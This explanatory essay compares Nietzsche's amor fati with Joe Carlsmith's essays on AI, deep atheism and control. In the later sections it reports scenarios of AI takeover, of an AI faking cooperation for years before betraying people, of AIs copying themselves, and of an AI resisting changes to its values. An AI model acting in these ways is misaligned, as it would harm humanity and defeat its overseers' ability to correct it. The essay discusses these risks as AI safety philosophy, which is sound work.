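# Nietzsche's amor fati and Joe Carlsmith's essays on AI and control

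## What did Nietzsche mean by loving fate?

Amor fati, Latin for "love of fate", is the German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche's name for an ideal of wanting nothing in one's life or in the world to be different. In his 2024 essay series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how people who do not trust the universe should balance loving it against controlling it, above all when they build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities or more. Carlsmith does not name Nietzsche or use the Latin phrase in the closing essay, so any comparison of their ideas is an interpretation.

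Nietzsche (1844–1900) wrote less about amor fati than its fame suggests. *Nietzsche and Amor Fati* (Han-Pile, 2009) identifies only seven passages that mention it, four of them in published works. *Anti-Stoic Lessons for the Concept of Amor Fati in Gay Science IV* (Gaasterland, 2016) counts ten, including those in letters and notebooks. Interpreters therefore rely on related texts, chiefly those about eternal recurrence, the idea that one's life and all of history will repeat forever without change.

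### From a New Year's wish to a formula for greatness

The phrase *amor fati* first appeared in print in 1882, in *The Gay Science*. Section 276, which opens the fourth part, is a New Year's resolution. Nietzsche wants to learn to see what is necessary in things as beautiful, and so to become one of those who make things beautiful. He resolves not to wage war on ugliness or accuse anyone, even the accusers. "Let looking away be my only negation!" he writes, and he hopes "some day" to be only a yes-sayer (translation used in Stern 2013, *Nietzsche, Amor Fati and The Gay Science*). He has not yet reached this goal, and while he still allows himself to look away, he is not saying yes to everything.

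Nietzsche introduces eternal recurrence in section 341, which *Selected Readings from and on Friedrich Nietzsche's "Eternal Recurrence"* includes in Thomas Common's old translation. A demon creeps up on a person in their loneliest hour and says they will live this life again innumerable times, with every pain, joy and sigh in the same order, down to the spider and the moonlight among the trees. The listener might fall down, gnash their teeth and curse the demon, or they might once have known a moment so tremendous that they would answer, "Thou art a God, and never did I hear aught more divine!"

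Someone whose life is not miserable may still curse the demon, because they have put up with the bad parts expecting them to end or something later to make up for them, and the demon takes away that expectation. Someone who blesses the demon shows that a person can want their life as it is, without expecting either.

The passage does not depend on the reader believing that time really repeats. Han-Pile reports that many commentators treat it as a thought experiment, and cites the philosopher Maudemarie Clark's comparison with a spouse who asks, "If you had to do it all over again, would you marry me again?" Replying that nobody can go back in time would dodge the question. The demon also says that there will be nothing new in the next round, so nobody in it could remember this one or notice the repetition. The news can therefore change only the listener's attitude to life now, and Nietzsche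 writes that the thought, if it took hold, would "transform thee, and perhaps crush thee".

Suppose Ruth was nineteen when her younger brother drowned. She left university to look after her parents, trained as a nurse in her home town, met her husband on the ward and had a daughter. At fifty, if a friend asks whether she has had a good life, she says yes and means it. The demon's question is harder because her brother would drown every time her life repeated, so she can't say yes with the unspoken exception "apart from the drowning".

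If Ruth says that she would live it all again for the sake of the work, the marriage and the child, she passes a version of the test in which the good parts outweigh the bad. Mollison (2018), in *Nietzsche contra stoicism*, calls this the weak reading of amor fati, on which a person loves life as a whole. His strong reading asks much more of her, because she would have to love each part, including the drowning, as necessary to that whole. A note published after Nietzsche's death supports the strong reading. There he calls amor fati his formula for affirming the world "without subtraction, exception or selection", and says that the sides of existence people have so far denied should seem desirable for their own sake.

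In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* (1883–85), whose hero is a wandering teacher, Nietzsche describes what might stop her. In the chapter called "Redemption" in the Standard Ebooks edition and "On Redemption" in newer translations, Zarathustra describes the human will as a prisoner. It can act on the future, but the past, "It was", is a stone it cannot roll. Since it cannot take revenge on time, it takes revenge on whatever can suffer and calls this "punishment". In the end, existence itself looks like a penalty that somebody must have deserved. For Ruth, this might mean thirty years of blaming the friend who lent her brother the boat, or blaming herself for staying at home.

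Zarathustra says that redemption would be to turn every "It was" into "Thus would I have it!" To do this, the will would have to learn to will backwards. When he comes to ask who could teach it this, he stops in alarm, then laughs and changes the subject. Nietzsche gives no method for doing it. Han-Pile suggests that humans cannot will backwards and that amor fati is the human substitute, which changes a person's relation to the past but leaves the past as it was. She adds that Nietzsche never makes this connection explicitly.

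In *Ecce Homo*, the autobiography he wrote in 1888, Nietzsche turns the wish into a formula for human greatness, which is to want "nothing to be different, not forward, not backwards, not in all eternity". He says one must love what is necessary. Bearing it is not enough, and hiding it is worse. Later in the book he claims to have achieved this love, writing that ten years of German silence about his work have not hurt him because amor fati is his "inmost nature". But he calls the silence "absurd" in the same passage, so it may have hurt him more than he admits.

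In the Leiden doctoral dissertation *Nietzsche's rejection of stoicism. A reinterpretation of Amor fati*, Gaasterland (2017) argues that both words in the phrase changed meaning between 1881/82 and 1888. At first, "amor" had overtones of greed and erotic desire, and "fatum" referred to something local. By 1888, "amor" meant total affirmation, and "fatum" included the history of the universe, with Nietzsche himself as a part of it. On this account, the early amor fati was meant to help the few who, like Nietzsche, found it hard to live as thinkers, not to make people in general happy. People now usually have the later, demanding ideal in mind.

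### Does one yes commit a person to everything?

Nietzsche sometimes writes as if affirming one good moment meant affirming the whole world. In another posthumous note, he says that if the soul has trembled with happiness just once, "all eternity was needed to produce this one event", and that in affirming the event we have affirmed eternity. Stern points out that in *Twilight of the Idols*, Nietzsche says that telling one person to change means demanding that everything change, even the past.

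The argument has two premises. Every event depends on the whole chain of events before it, and anyone who affirms an event must also affirm everything it depended on. Affirming one event therefore means affirming the entire past. If earlier events also strictly determine later ones, the future could not differ unless the past did, so affirming that event means affirming the future too.

The first premise is reasonable. Ruth's daughter would not exist if Ruth had stayed at university. But the second premise fails. Han-Pile, discussing other people's suffering, observes that we can love someone without loving everything that made them who they are, and that love often makes us deplore what harmed them. So Ruth can adore her daughter and still think the drowning was simply terrible.

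She cannot, though, coherently want this daughter and also want a past in which her brother lived and the daughter was never born. The argument shows that she must choose between whole pasts and cannot combine the parts she likes from each. That supports at most the weak reading. It does not settle which past she should choose, since she can value a moment without thinking it worth everything that had to happen for it.

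Mollison tries to argue from the weak reading to the strong one using Nietzsche's idea of overcoming, in which a person turns an obstacle into a stimulus. If suffering is an essential part of the achievements that make a life valuable, removing the suffering would make the life worse. Nietzsche saw his own long illness this way and said he owed his philosophy to it. Similarly, Ruth may owe her gift with bereaved families to the worst day of her life.

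But plenty of pain contributes to nothing, and Mollison concedes that such pain might remain regrettable. He replies that Nietzsche, having denied that the world has purposes, also denied that anything in it is an accident, which makes it hard to distinguish relevant from irrelevant suffering. This reply seems inadequate, because an event can be necessary, in the sense that it had to happen, without having made anything better.

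### Resignation and the Stoics

Someone who has stopped fighting the facts may look, from outside, much like someone who loves them. In *Ecce Homo*, Nietzsche calls giving up the fight "Russian fatalism", after the soldier who finds the campaign too hard and finally lies down in the snow. He practised it himself during his illness, when he stopped reacting and so saved the strength that resentment would have used up. Han-Pile treats this fatalism as a possible forerunner of amor fati, a way to stay alive until one has the courage for something more.

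Loving fate differs from the resignation of Arthur Schopenhauer, the philosopher who influenced Nietzsche most. Schopenhauer took endless suffering as a reason to give up willing altogether. Nietzsche wanted to face the same suffering and become more attached to life.

The Stoics are harder to tell apart from Nietzsche. Epictetus, a former slave who taught philosophy in the Roman Empire, advised his readers to wish for things to happen as they do happen. The emperor Marcus Aurelius wrote that the good man loves and welcomes whatever fate brings. Tidman (2026), in *Nietzsche's Love of Fate and Life's Eternal Recurrence*, concludes that Stoics such as Epictetus fully lived amor fati, despite Nietzsche's criticisms of them. The scholar Michael Ure also thinks Nietzsche's advice mirrors that of Epictetus.

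But in an 1881 notebook entry, which Mollison translates, Nietzsche calls Stoicism "highly repugnant" and complains that the Stoic is in the end forced to say "all that comes to me is right; I want nothing different". Seven years later he praised nearly the same words as greatness, so his objection is to how the Stoic arrives at them.

Nietzsche objected to the Stoics' treatment of feeling. They held that virtue is the only good, that bodily pain is strictly neither good nor bad, and that grief rests on a mistaken judgement that something outside our control can harm us. Nietzsche replies that people who have deadened themselves to distress have nothing left to overcome, and he compares them to someone who embraces a statue in winter after growing too dull to feel the cold. He also rejected the Stoic belief that a divine reason orders nature for the good of the whole, because he saw chaos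 without purpose. Events are easier to welcome if one thinks that providence arranged them. A Stoic Ruth would train herself to judge that the drowning harmed nothing of true worth. For Nietzsche, she would have to fully grieve the drowning as a real loss, expect no plan behind it, and love the life that contains it.

Gaasterland considers Stoic influence on the idea "unlikely at best". Nietzsche coined the phrase after Stoicism had disappointed him. He now saw the pursuit of truth as a dangerous passion that requires pain and strong feeling, while the Stoics prescribed calm. In section 306 of *The Gay Science*, in the same part as the New Year's resolution, he mocks the Stoic who trains himself to swallow stones, worms, glass shards and scorpions without nausea.

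Gaasterland grants that nobody can prove whether the Stoics influenced Nietzsche's idea of amor fati. Nietzsche was reading Epictetus and Marcus Aurelius around the time of the 1881 note, and he could have borrowed a sentence from the Stoics even while attacking them. It is well established that his doctrine differs from theirs, but less certain that they did not influence him.

### Can anyone love fate at all?

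Han-Pile identifies two paradoxes in the idea of loving fate. First, love seems to require that we see something good in its object, yet anyone's fate includes illness, bereavement and death, so we are supposed to love what repels us. Second, fate takes its course whether we love it or not, so loving it seems pointless. The Roman writer Cicero recorded a similar ancient argument that if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover with or without a doctor, so there is no point in calling one.

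Her solution draws on a distinction between two kinds of love, which she takes from the theologian Anders Nygren. In eros, the love that Plato describes, we love a thing because we value it. We want to possess it, and education can refine our sense of what deserves our love. In agape, the New Testament's word for God's love of sinners, we value a thing because we love it. This love does not depend on the object's merit, and it gives the object a worth it did not have before.

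Section 276 allows either reading. If the love is eros, Nietzsche proposes to train himself to see necessity as attractive, and the demon's challenge lets him assess his life as a whole and see whether the verdict is positive. Han-Pile thinks this reading is bound to fail, because judging one's life positively is not the same as loving it. She remarks that one can value the British public transport system without loving it. Ruth could conclude that her life is worth repeating and will its return, yet feel nothing like love for it and be unable to make herself love it by an effort of will.

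So Han-Pile prefers agape. She points to Nietzsche's hope of making things beautiful, and to the wording "let that be my love", which suggests a love that a person allows to happen. Ancient Greek had a grammatical form, the middle voice, for processes in which the subject takes part without being in control. On this reading, the demon's listener imagines the scene rather than calculating an answer, finds out how they feel about their life, and may come away changed. Han-Pile finds a second route in Nietzsche, long and severe suffering, which can produce the courage and clear sight that make such love more likely.

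Both paradoxes then lose their force. It no longer matters how repellent fate was beforehand. Loving fate doesn't alter events or stop the pain, but it does change the person, who is freed from bitterness and notices small pleasures that healthy people overlook.

Stern objects that there is little textual basis for this reading. Han-Pile does not discuss the section of *The Gay Science* called "One must learn to love", where Nietzsche says that we come to love anything as we come to love a piece of music, through patience and habit, until we see its beauty. In her terms, this is eros. Stern proposes instead that the necessity in section 276 is human error. On this view, we have to think in order to live, our thinking always distorts, and Nietzsche hopes to love that condition by making it beautiful, as artists do. Stern admits that the result looks rather like wishful thinking.

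Stern seems to have the better case against agape for the 1882 text, where Nietzsche explicitly says he wants to "learn more and more". Han-Pile's reading fits Nietzsche's writing from 1888 better, because there he says that he loves fate but gives no reasons. If Gaasterland is right that the idea changed in between, Stern and Han-Pile may each be describing a different stage of it.

Han-Pile acknowledges that a person can prepare for this love but cannot produce it at will. It can be self-deception, as when people ashamed of feeling powerless persuade themselves that they love their lot, but she holds that it need not be. It may also fade, or an ordeal may be too much for it. Nietzsche's need for Russian fatalism suggests that he could not sustain it all his life.

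Han-Pile also argues that loving my own fate does not commit me to loving what other people suffer, so Ruth might come to love her life without loving what happened to her brother in the water. Stern doubts that the later Nietzsche allows this separation, because in *Twilight of the Idols* he makes each person an inseparable part of the whole. Last, Han-Pile suggests that readers who think some things should never be loved may see the fact that amor fati can fail as a safeguard against too much love.

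## Why does Carlsmith think distrust of the world breeds a drive to control it?

Nietzsche denied that any providence arranges events for the good, and asked whether a person could love them anyway. Carlsmith starts from a similar denial but examines how it may lead people to decide that they had better take charge of the world themselves.

Carlsmith published the ten essays between January and June 2024 and summarized them in a lecture at Stanford University that October, while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. They respond to the writers who did most to publicize the danger of AI, especially Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but also the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Both warn that an AI with the wrong goals could wipe out humanity. Carlsmith shares that fear, but he also worries about where the philosophy behind it can lead. In his introduction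 to the series, *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, he says he is interested in the momentum of Yudkowsky's ideas, whether or not Yudkowsky himself follows them all the way.

### From distrust to control

The argument begins with what Carlsmith calls deep atheism, a fundamental mistrust of both Nature and intelligence. A deep atheist believes that no perfectly good being underlies reality, so nothing guarantees that what exists is good. A deep atheist also believes that intelligent agents do not come to share the same values as they get smarter. However good a chess program gets at chess, it does not start trying to help the meek. A creature that cared only about paperclips could reflect on its values indefinitely, but it would only be working out what counts as a paperclip. We expect advanced aliens to agree with us about mathematics, because they would be studying the same thing,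 but a deep atheist does not expect them to agree with us about what is worth wanting.

Carlsmith asks his audience to imagine every possible arrangement of the matter in the lecture room and to rate each one as good, neutral or bad. A few arrangements contain happy people and a few contain people in pain, but nearly all the rest are scattered matter of no value to anyone. When Yudkowsky and others talk about an AI filling the universe with "paperclips", they mean any pointless outcome of this kind. If good arrangements are so rare, the world is unlikely to end up in one unless someone steers it there.

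Carlsmith then borrows two terms from Chinese thought and uses them in a narrower sense, yang for acting and controlling, and yin for receiving and letting go. Letting go of something you care about usually means trusting whatever will determine what happens to it. When Ruth, the nurse whose brother drowned, lets her daughter learn to sail, she trusts the instructor, the boat and the weather. A deep atheist has little of this trust. They can't leave the outcome to competition either, because competition rewards power, and anyone willing to sacrifice something good for more power gains an edge.

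If you are a deep atheist, you therefore conclude that the future will be good only if an agent who shares your values controls it, and no other agent shares them as fully as you do.

Yudkowsky adds that even a small difference in values could be disastrous, because value is "fragile". Carlsmith repeats Yudkowsky's example of a future in which all our values survive except our dislike of boredom. Its inhabitants might replay a single perfect experience forever.

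This reasoning compares two scores. U is how good an outcome is by your true values, and V is how good it is by a slightly wrong copy of them. Among everyday options, those with a high V also tend to have a high U. But an immensely powerful AI would search through all possible arrangements of matter, where the two scores may no longer be related. If they aren't, the outcome with the highest possible V has the same expected U as an arrangement picked at random, which is close to zero if the ranking of the room is right.

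### Where the argument is loose

Carlsmith calls the ranking of possible arrangements of matter in the room a "hazy intuition" and says it is far from airtight. It depends on what you value, since someone who cared only about preventing suffering would be fine with nearly every arrangement. It also describes matter that nobody has arranged. Sailing instructors and AIs trained on human writing are not random arrangements of matter, so we cannot judge from the ranking alone how far to trust them.

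Carlsmith also says that the fragility argument needs a much fuller account of when and why U and V diverge. He thinks one of the weaker parts of the case for AI risk is the claim that almost all intelligent agents will seek power in dangerous ways. An agent that is easily satisfied, or that cares only about the near future, has little to gain from ruling the universe. Being willing to accept power that had no downsides, moral or otherwise, is also very different from plotting to seize it.

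In a 2024 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Carlsmith how an AI that had learned from everything people have written could end up wanting paperclips. Carlsmith replied that paperclips are a human concept too. He expects advanced AIs to understand human morality in detail, but doubts that what developers train them to say will reveal what they would choose if they could take over. This is a good reason not to feel safe, though we can't tell from it how likely a takeover is.

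### People can be paperclippers too

The argument applies to people as well as machines. Carlsmith points out that if small differences in values are fatal once someone has unlimited power, then the universe your mother or best friend would build might be as worthless to you as one full of paperclips.

Real disagreements suggest that the worry is plausible. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. They agree about most everyday cases, but with total power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would empty it. Carlsmith follows the reasoning to the conclusion that you cannot trust even your future self, because reading a book or falling in love might slightly change what you value.

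Yudkowsky does not go that far, and he still trusts human hearts to some degree. One could defend that trust by supposing that people's values would converge if they reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He thinks many people would create a much better future than an AI that filled the world with paperclips. But he points out that people have never shared a single set of values, and that they live together partly because nobody has had the power to impose theirs on everyone else. AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on goals that their makers or humanity would endorse, is therefore partly a problem of the balance of power.

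Carlsmith claims that we can expect to be treated badly if agents who don't care about us hold nearly all the power. A reader of his essay objected that if every newcomer with different values made us worse off, ordinary population growth would be bad for us, and it doesn't seem to be. This is a good argument against fearing all agents whose values differ from ours, but it doesn't count against Carlsmith's narrower claim.

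### What can go wrong with control

Carlsmith finds some versions of deep atheism plausible, and he warns against rejecting it for what it might be used to justify, since true beliefs can have frightening uses. But he fears the behaviour it can encourage, starting with contempt for other people's boundaries.

An AI that took over the world to make paperclips would kill, steal and overthrow governments, and those acts would be wrong whatever it did with the universe afterwards. A person who did the same things to promote happiness would wrong people in the same way. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, named after the paperclip-making AI, Carlsmith (2024) observes that a utilitarian with enough power would in theory have reason to replace human bodies with something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

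Yet people who fear such an AI sometimes want similar power for their own side. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who wants a "Gardener over the entire universe" to protect human values from ruthless competition. Alexander acknowledges in the same essay that central control risks another Stalin.

Control can also turn into tyranny over future generations. If the future depends on the values of whoever is in charge, people today may be tempted to settle those values now. The Christian writer C. S. Lewis attacked this ambition in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), and Carlsmith devotes an essay to answering him.

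Lewis believed in an objective moral law, which he called the Tao. He imagined a generation of "conditioners" who no longer believe in it and have the science to decide what everyone after them will value. He compared traditional teachers to grown birds teaching young birds to fly, because the same law bound teacher and pupil, and the conditioners to poultry-keepers, who shape the birds for their own purposes. He concluded that without a belief in objective value, all rule is tyranny. AI researchers who doubt that such a law exists and want to choose the values of powerful AIs look uncomfortably like his conditioners.

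Carlsmith replies that even if Lewis's conclusion were true, the fact that it is frightening would not be evidence that the moral law exists. He also thinks the conclusion is false. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who wants only paperclips, and you divert it to a button that creates Bob, who loves joy and is glad to be alive. You have influenced what the future will value without overriding anyone's wishes. Breaking into Alice's house while she slept and rewiring her brain to make her like Bob would override her wishes.

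Bob is also free, even if you knew when you created him what he would choose. He acts on his own reasons, as he would if blind chance had produced him. Carlsmith relies here on compatibilism, the view that a choice can be free even if something caused it. He adds that people can object to brainwashing without believing in an objective moral law, and that even a true moral law would not make it right to force people to believe in it.

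This is a convincing answer to Lewis's claim that shaping future values must be tyranny. It is less reassuring about AI, as Carlsmith admits, because developers adjust a neural network repeatedly rather than creating a finished Bob all at once. Partway through, they may have an Alice who does not want to be changed.

Carlsmith thinks even this might be justified in self-defence. If the only way to stop a Nazi from killing five children were to shoot him with a dart that made him permanently kind, Carlsmith would allow it. He would judge it very differently if the target were a law-abiding neighbour who stacked boxes of paperclips in her backyard. By the same standard, it is easier to justify making an AI respect other people's basic boundaries than making it our ideal servant.

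Refusing to influence future values at all would leave them to other people or to chance. Carlsmith sees no reason to prefer unguided nature, which produced smallpox and parasitic wasps. He also points out that humans are part of nature, so their choices are too.

### Niceness, boundaries and green

Carlsmith looks for remedies in ordinary morality, because people have always had to live with others who want different things. One is niceness, which he describes as giving some weight to what others want just because they want it. Another is liberal tolerance, which respects boundaries. Carlsmith says that if your neighbour spends every weekend in the backyard on a hobby you find pointless, you don't get to go in and rearrange things, even if your neighbour would enjoy another hobby more. Tolerance has limits, since nobody may torture people in their backyard. These norms also help rivals avoid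 fighting, so even selfish agents have some reason to follow them.

In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, Wei Dai, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, argued against handing much of the universe to AIs with different values, because humans might later discover what was right and no longer have the means to do it. Carlsmith replied that AI programmers could use the same argument to keep power from the rest of humanity. Dai answered that programmers who did so would provoke conflict, and that small groups have a poor record of solving moral questions by themselves. Those are good reasons for people to share power with one another, but they don't settle what people would owe to AIs.

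You can tolerate your neighbours and still hold them in contempt. Carlsmith wants something warmer as well, which he calls "green". The name comes from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, whose five colours he uses to sort people's motives. White stands for morality, blue for knowledge, black for power and red for passion. Green is harder to define, but he associates it with humility, tradition, respect for nature and letting things be.

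Green includes a respect for others that does not depend on sharing their values or admiring their abilities, and a joy in meeting something you do not control. Deep atheists tend to assume that unlimited power would be best, because it would let them shape everything as they wished. Carlsmith thinks this misdescribes what people value. But he also thinks that simple versions of green lead people to accept things they should fight. Smallpox was natural, and humanity was right to get rid of it. In the closing essay of the series, he praises some kinds of yang outright.

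Carlsmith's series opens with a warning about trusting too much. He tells the story of Timothy Treadwell, an environmental activist who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in an Alaskan national park. Treadwell petted the bears, talked to them and said he would die for them. He refused to carry bear spray or put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003 one of the bears killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Werner Herzog, who directed the documentary *Grizzly Man* about him, saw in the bears' faces only "the overwhelming indifference of nature".

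Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right to see the bears as fellow creatures, but they were still dangerous. He expects the same of some AIs. AIs may be even easier to misjudge than bears, because developers train them to seem human and they may have their own reasons to pretend.

### When is control justified?

Niceness may not work on an AI that only pretends to return it. One LessWrong reader, who admired the series, rejected the suggestion that niceness and boundaries could guide a practical answer to AI risk, writing that "no such viable plan exists". In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes took no firm position but suggested several reasons why such a plan might fail. Attack may become easier than defence, and an AI that needs allies could simply copy itself. An AI might also have the patience to fake cooperation for years and then betray everyone, which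 few people can do.

Carlsmith does not claim to have such a plan. He writes in his introduction that niceness, liberalism and boundaries are not enough by themselves to secure a good future, and that philosophy can distract from the technical problem of building AIs that do not kill people. The objection is therefore a reason not to rely on his remedies for safety, but people can still consider them when deciding how to use whatever control they have.

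Carlsmith told Patel that people use the word "alignment" for different goals. A minimal one is that AIs do not kill people or violently take power from them. A much broader one is that the future goes well once AIs are part of society. He thinks control is easiest to justify for the minimal goal, because almost everyone accepts using force in self-defence or to uphold basic rules of peace. Trying to steer the whole future needs a separate justification.

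The risk also has to be real. If terrorists were building a bioweapon that could kill nearly everyone, most people would want someone to stop them. Carlsmith thinks many would also want someone to stop a group creating an equal risk by accident. But governments can use such dangers as an excuse to expand their power, so he wants people to examine the evidence in each case.

Even then, Carlsmith rejects the idea of accepting a dictator and trying to pick the right one. He wants power to stay spread among many people and institutions. Patel suggested that AIs from different companies might keep one another in check. Carlsmith answered that this would help only if people could control at least some of them. If every company used the same methods, all of their AIs might go wrong in the same way, and none would be acting on behalf of humans.

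People feel entitled to do a great deal in self-defence against an outside invader, but Carlsmith thinks their position is different if they carelessly built the invader themselves.

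## How can one love a world one does not trust?

A deep atheist could easily come to hate the world, or see it only as raw material for something better. In *Loving a world you don't trust*, the essay that closed his series in June 2024, Carlsmith accepts most of the distrust and argues that it leaves room for love. He had worked on the same problem in his 2021 essay *Problems of evil*.

### Bad things are bad

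Carlsmith first defends anger. After praising yin at length, he worried that he had begun to say soft, pretty things about a world full of pain. People who like green often look for something sacred in death and decay, because they want to trust nature and nature is full of both. A deep atheist has no such reason and can admit that some bad things are simply bad. Carlsmith thinks we should try to understand a dark thing before we fight it, but we rarely have time to understand it fully. He thinks people are right to fight some things anyway, such as cancer cells and invading Nazi soldiers.

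Carlsmith quotes an essay that Yudkowsky wrote about the death of his brother Yehuda at nineteen. Yudkowsky refuses to say that Yehuda has "passed on" or is "resting in peace", because Yehuda no longer exists. He writes that if there were a God, he would be angry enough to burn down God on his throne. Since there is none, he is angry at a world where fifty-five million people die every year, and he wants to remake it. Carlsmith thinks this may be the best thing Yudkowsky has written.

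Carlsmith wants a love of the world that does not need a theodicy, an attempt to justify the world's suffering by some good it serves. Anyone who told Ruth at her brother's funeral that his death served some larger purpose would have been offering her a theodicy.

He also wants to keep what he calls humanism, which means looking directly at an uncaring universe, taking responsibility for one's actions, and working with others to make life gentler. He pictures people around a campfire on a dark winter night. Humanists in his sense can care about animals, and they don't have to be human themselves.

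One of Carlsmith's models is *Angels in America*, Tony Kushner's play about the AIDS epidemic in 1980s New York. Its hero, Prior Walter, is ill with AIDS when an angel tells him that God has abandoned heaven. She wants him to become a prophet and persuade humanity to stop moving and exploring, but he refuses. When he reaches heaven, the other angels tell him that worse horrors are coming and that death would be a mercy. He doesn't dispute the horrors. He has seen people go on living in agony, and he wants more life anyway. He also tells the angels that they should sue God if he ever dares to come back.

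### Predicting the world and loving it

Prior is furious with the world and still wants to live in it. Carlsmith explains how both attitudes can make sense together by separating our forecast of how something will behave from the rest of our attitude toward it. He calls something trustworthy, roughly, when we can count on it to end up good, so that it is safe to let go. You can see a grizzly bear as a fellow creature, as Treadwell did, and still carry bear spray. You can love your five-year-old son without letting him manage the household finances, and you can find a mountain beautiful even if you would die trying to climb it.

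These examples show that love and distrust are compatible, but they are weaker evidence that the universe deserves love. It is easy to say what people love about a child or a mountain, but the universe also contains everything that made Yudkowsky angry.

People who make the same forecast can feel very differently about the universe, and Carlsmith places them on a spectrum. At one end is H. P. Lovecraft, the American horror writer, who thought that if we pieced all our knowledge together, we would go mad or flee into a new dark age. At the other end is the astronomer Carl Sagan, who looked at the same universe with wonder. In the middle are people for whom reality as a whole means nothing in particular. Carlsmith remembers a speaker at a student atheist club who suggested replacing the meaning that religion provides with something like ultimate frisbee, which is fun and brings people together.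 Carlsmith likes frisbee, but he thinks that people who settle for it have stopped paying attention to most of reality.

Carlsmith places himself at Sagan's end. He admits that a single line is too simple, because it puts someone who never thinks about the universe in the same place as someone who has thought hard about it and found it meaningless. In *Notes on deep atheism*, Nielsen (2025) adds that people seldom reach their position by weighing evidence. A parent who loses a child to cancer may feel differently about the universe, though their estimate of infant mortality has not changed. If Nielsen is right, an argument is unlikely to move many people from Lovecraft's end to Sagan's.

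### Can everything be holy?

Carlsmith calls the attitude at Sagan's end "existential positive", a reverence for or affirmation of reality itself, not only its pleasant parts. *Problems of evil* explains how an attitude can widen in this way. You might look at a man suffering in hospital and see only his suffering, or you might also see in it the sickness of a whole society, or something wrong with existence itself. That last view would be existential negative. The poet Allen Ginsberg went just as far in the other direction when he declared in 1956 that everything is holy, including body parts considered impolite to mention.

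If everything is holy, then so are genocide, cancer and Alzheimer's disease. And if things are holy simply because they are real, even the worst possible world would be holy if it existed. Religious believers face a similar difficulty in explaining why a good and all-powerful God allows so much suffering, which is known as the problem of evil. Carlsmith thinks this problem threatens their love of God as well as their belief. After C. S. Lewis's wife died of cancer, he still believed in God but feared that God was not good. People who don't believe in God can lose their love of reality in the same way.

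Some theologians replied that evil is only an absence of good, so everything real is good. Carlsmith finds this unstable, because it is hard to see how something that isn't really there could do so much harm. Others try to go beyond the difference between good and bad. Carlsmith quotes the Persian poet Rumi, who wrote of a field beyond ideas of right and wrong. But if nothing about the field is good, there is no reason to want to go there. Affirmation means something because there are things we do not affirm. If a person said yes to every possible thing, we would learn nothing about what they loved, and we could hardly tell their affirmation from indifference.

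The philosopher Yujin Nagasawa makes a related argument against pantheists, who believe that the world is God. He argues that a whole with too much evil in it could not be divine, as Aakko (2024) reports in the review *Yujin Nagasawa, The Problem of Evil for Atheists*. This answers a reply open to pantheists, that the world may be divine as a whole even if some parts are not, just as an aeroplane can fly although its seats cannot.

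By 2024 Carlsmith had conceded much of this. He observes that even people who call everything holy mostly revere things like stars, music and light in the trees, and seldom parasites or greasy forks. He concludes that most spirituality without God does not revere bare existence, since a hell would have existence too.

One could stop there, loving the good parts of reality and feeling nothing about the whole. In the 2021 essay, Carlsmith treats this as a kind of secularism. It leads back towards control, because someone who judges reality only by its merits will want to reshape whatever falls short. He cites the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who called himself spiritual in that he wanted to turn all the stars into machines for producing moral value.

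### Loving something despite its faults

For an alternative, Carlsmith turns to the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, who described two archetypes of parental love. Father love assesses the child and gives as much love as the child has earned, while mother love accepts the child regardless. Parents of either sex can show both, so Carlsmith suggests calling them assessment love and acceptance love.

A mother who approved of whatever her child did would have the same problem as Ginsberg. Carlsmith therefore adopts a suggestion from the researcher Katja Grace, who described a mother's love as unconditional commitment. This mother sees her son's faults as clearly as the father does and trusts him no more with money. But the father might eventually give up on him, while she stays on his side and remains attentive. She can love him without calling his faults good, which Ginsberg's declaration doesn't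 allow.

A parent could remain committed and still do nothing, though. The English essayist G. K. Chesterton gives a reason to act when he compares his acceptance of the universe to patriotism. He thinks of the world as a family fortress, which needs its defenders most when things go badly, rather than a seaside lodging-house that guests leave if they are miserable. On this view, the world's sadness is a further reason to love it, and one should hate what is wrong with it as fiercely as one loves it.

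A commenter on Carlsmith's 2021 essay recognized the feeling from living in the San Francisco Bay Area, where bad government disappointed them but didn't make them love the place less. Prior has the same loyalty in Kushner's play. His symptoms disappear in heaven, but he tells the angels that the earth is his home and he wants to go back, and the symptoms return as he leaves.

Someone this loyal may still be looking for something to blame. Carlsmith answers that a universe with no mind behind it is innocent. Evolution produced predators and parasites because certain genes happened to get copied, regardless of the pain that resulted. If you trace the causes of a harm back from an enemy to their body, neurons, genes and atoms, you eventually reach something nobody could blame. Carlsmith grants that "not evil" can seem like little comfort compared with "good", but he finds it makes the world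 easier to love. Ruth might stop hating the water that drowned her brother if she fully accepted that water cannot mean anyone harm.

People are different, because they often know what they are doing. Suppose the friend who lent Ruth's brother the boat knew that it leaked. Carlsmith doesn't want to excuse such a person by explaining the act in terms of atoms, so he adds forgiveness, which can apply to the guilty.

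His example again comes from *Angels in America*. Roy Cohn, a lawyer who helped send Ethel Rosenberg to the electric chair, is dying of AIDS, and her ghost haunts him. She came to see whether she could forgive him, but she can only enjoy his misery. He dies without repenting. His nurse, Belize, asks Louis, who also hates Cohn, to say Kaddish, the Jewish prayer for the dead. Louis cannot remember the words, so the ghost speaks them and he prays along with her. Both finish by calling Cohn a son of a bitch. Their opinion of him has not changed, but they grieve for him as part of a world that also produced AIDS and electric chairs.

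Cohn can no longer hurt anyone, and Carlsmith acknowledges that it is easier to forgive an enemy who has lost. While evil is winning, forgiveness may be the wrong response. But he suspects that people in a better future will look back on us as we look back on slaveholders, and that we will need the same forgiveness from them.

Carlsmith thinks that if hell existed, we should destroy it, not love it. We could love the people in it and what it might have been, but loving it as it was would betray our own hearts. Assessment love therefore sets a limit on acceptance love. Carlsmith doesn't say how bad a world would have to be to reach that limit, so it is hard to know how far above it ours is. He also hedges in a footnote, saying that if there were any way to love hell, it would probably come from the same mindless silence he finds beneath the world's pain.

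### Creating God

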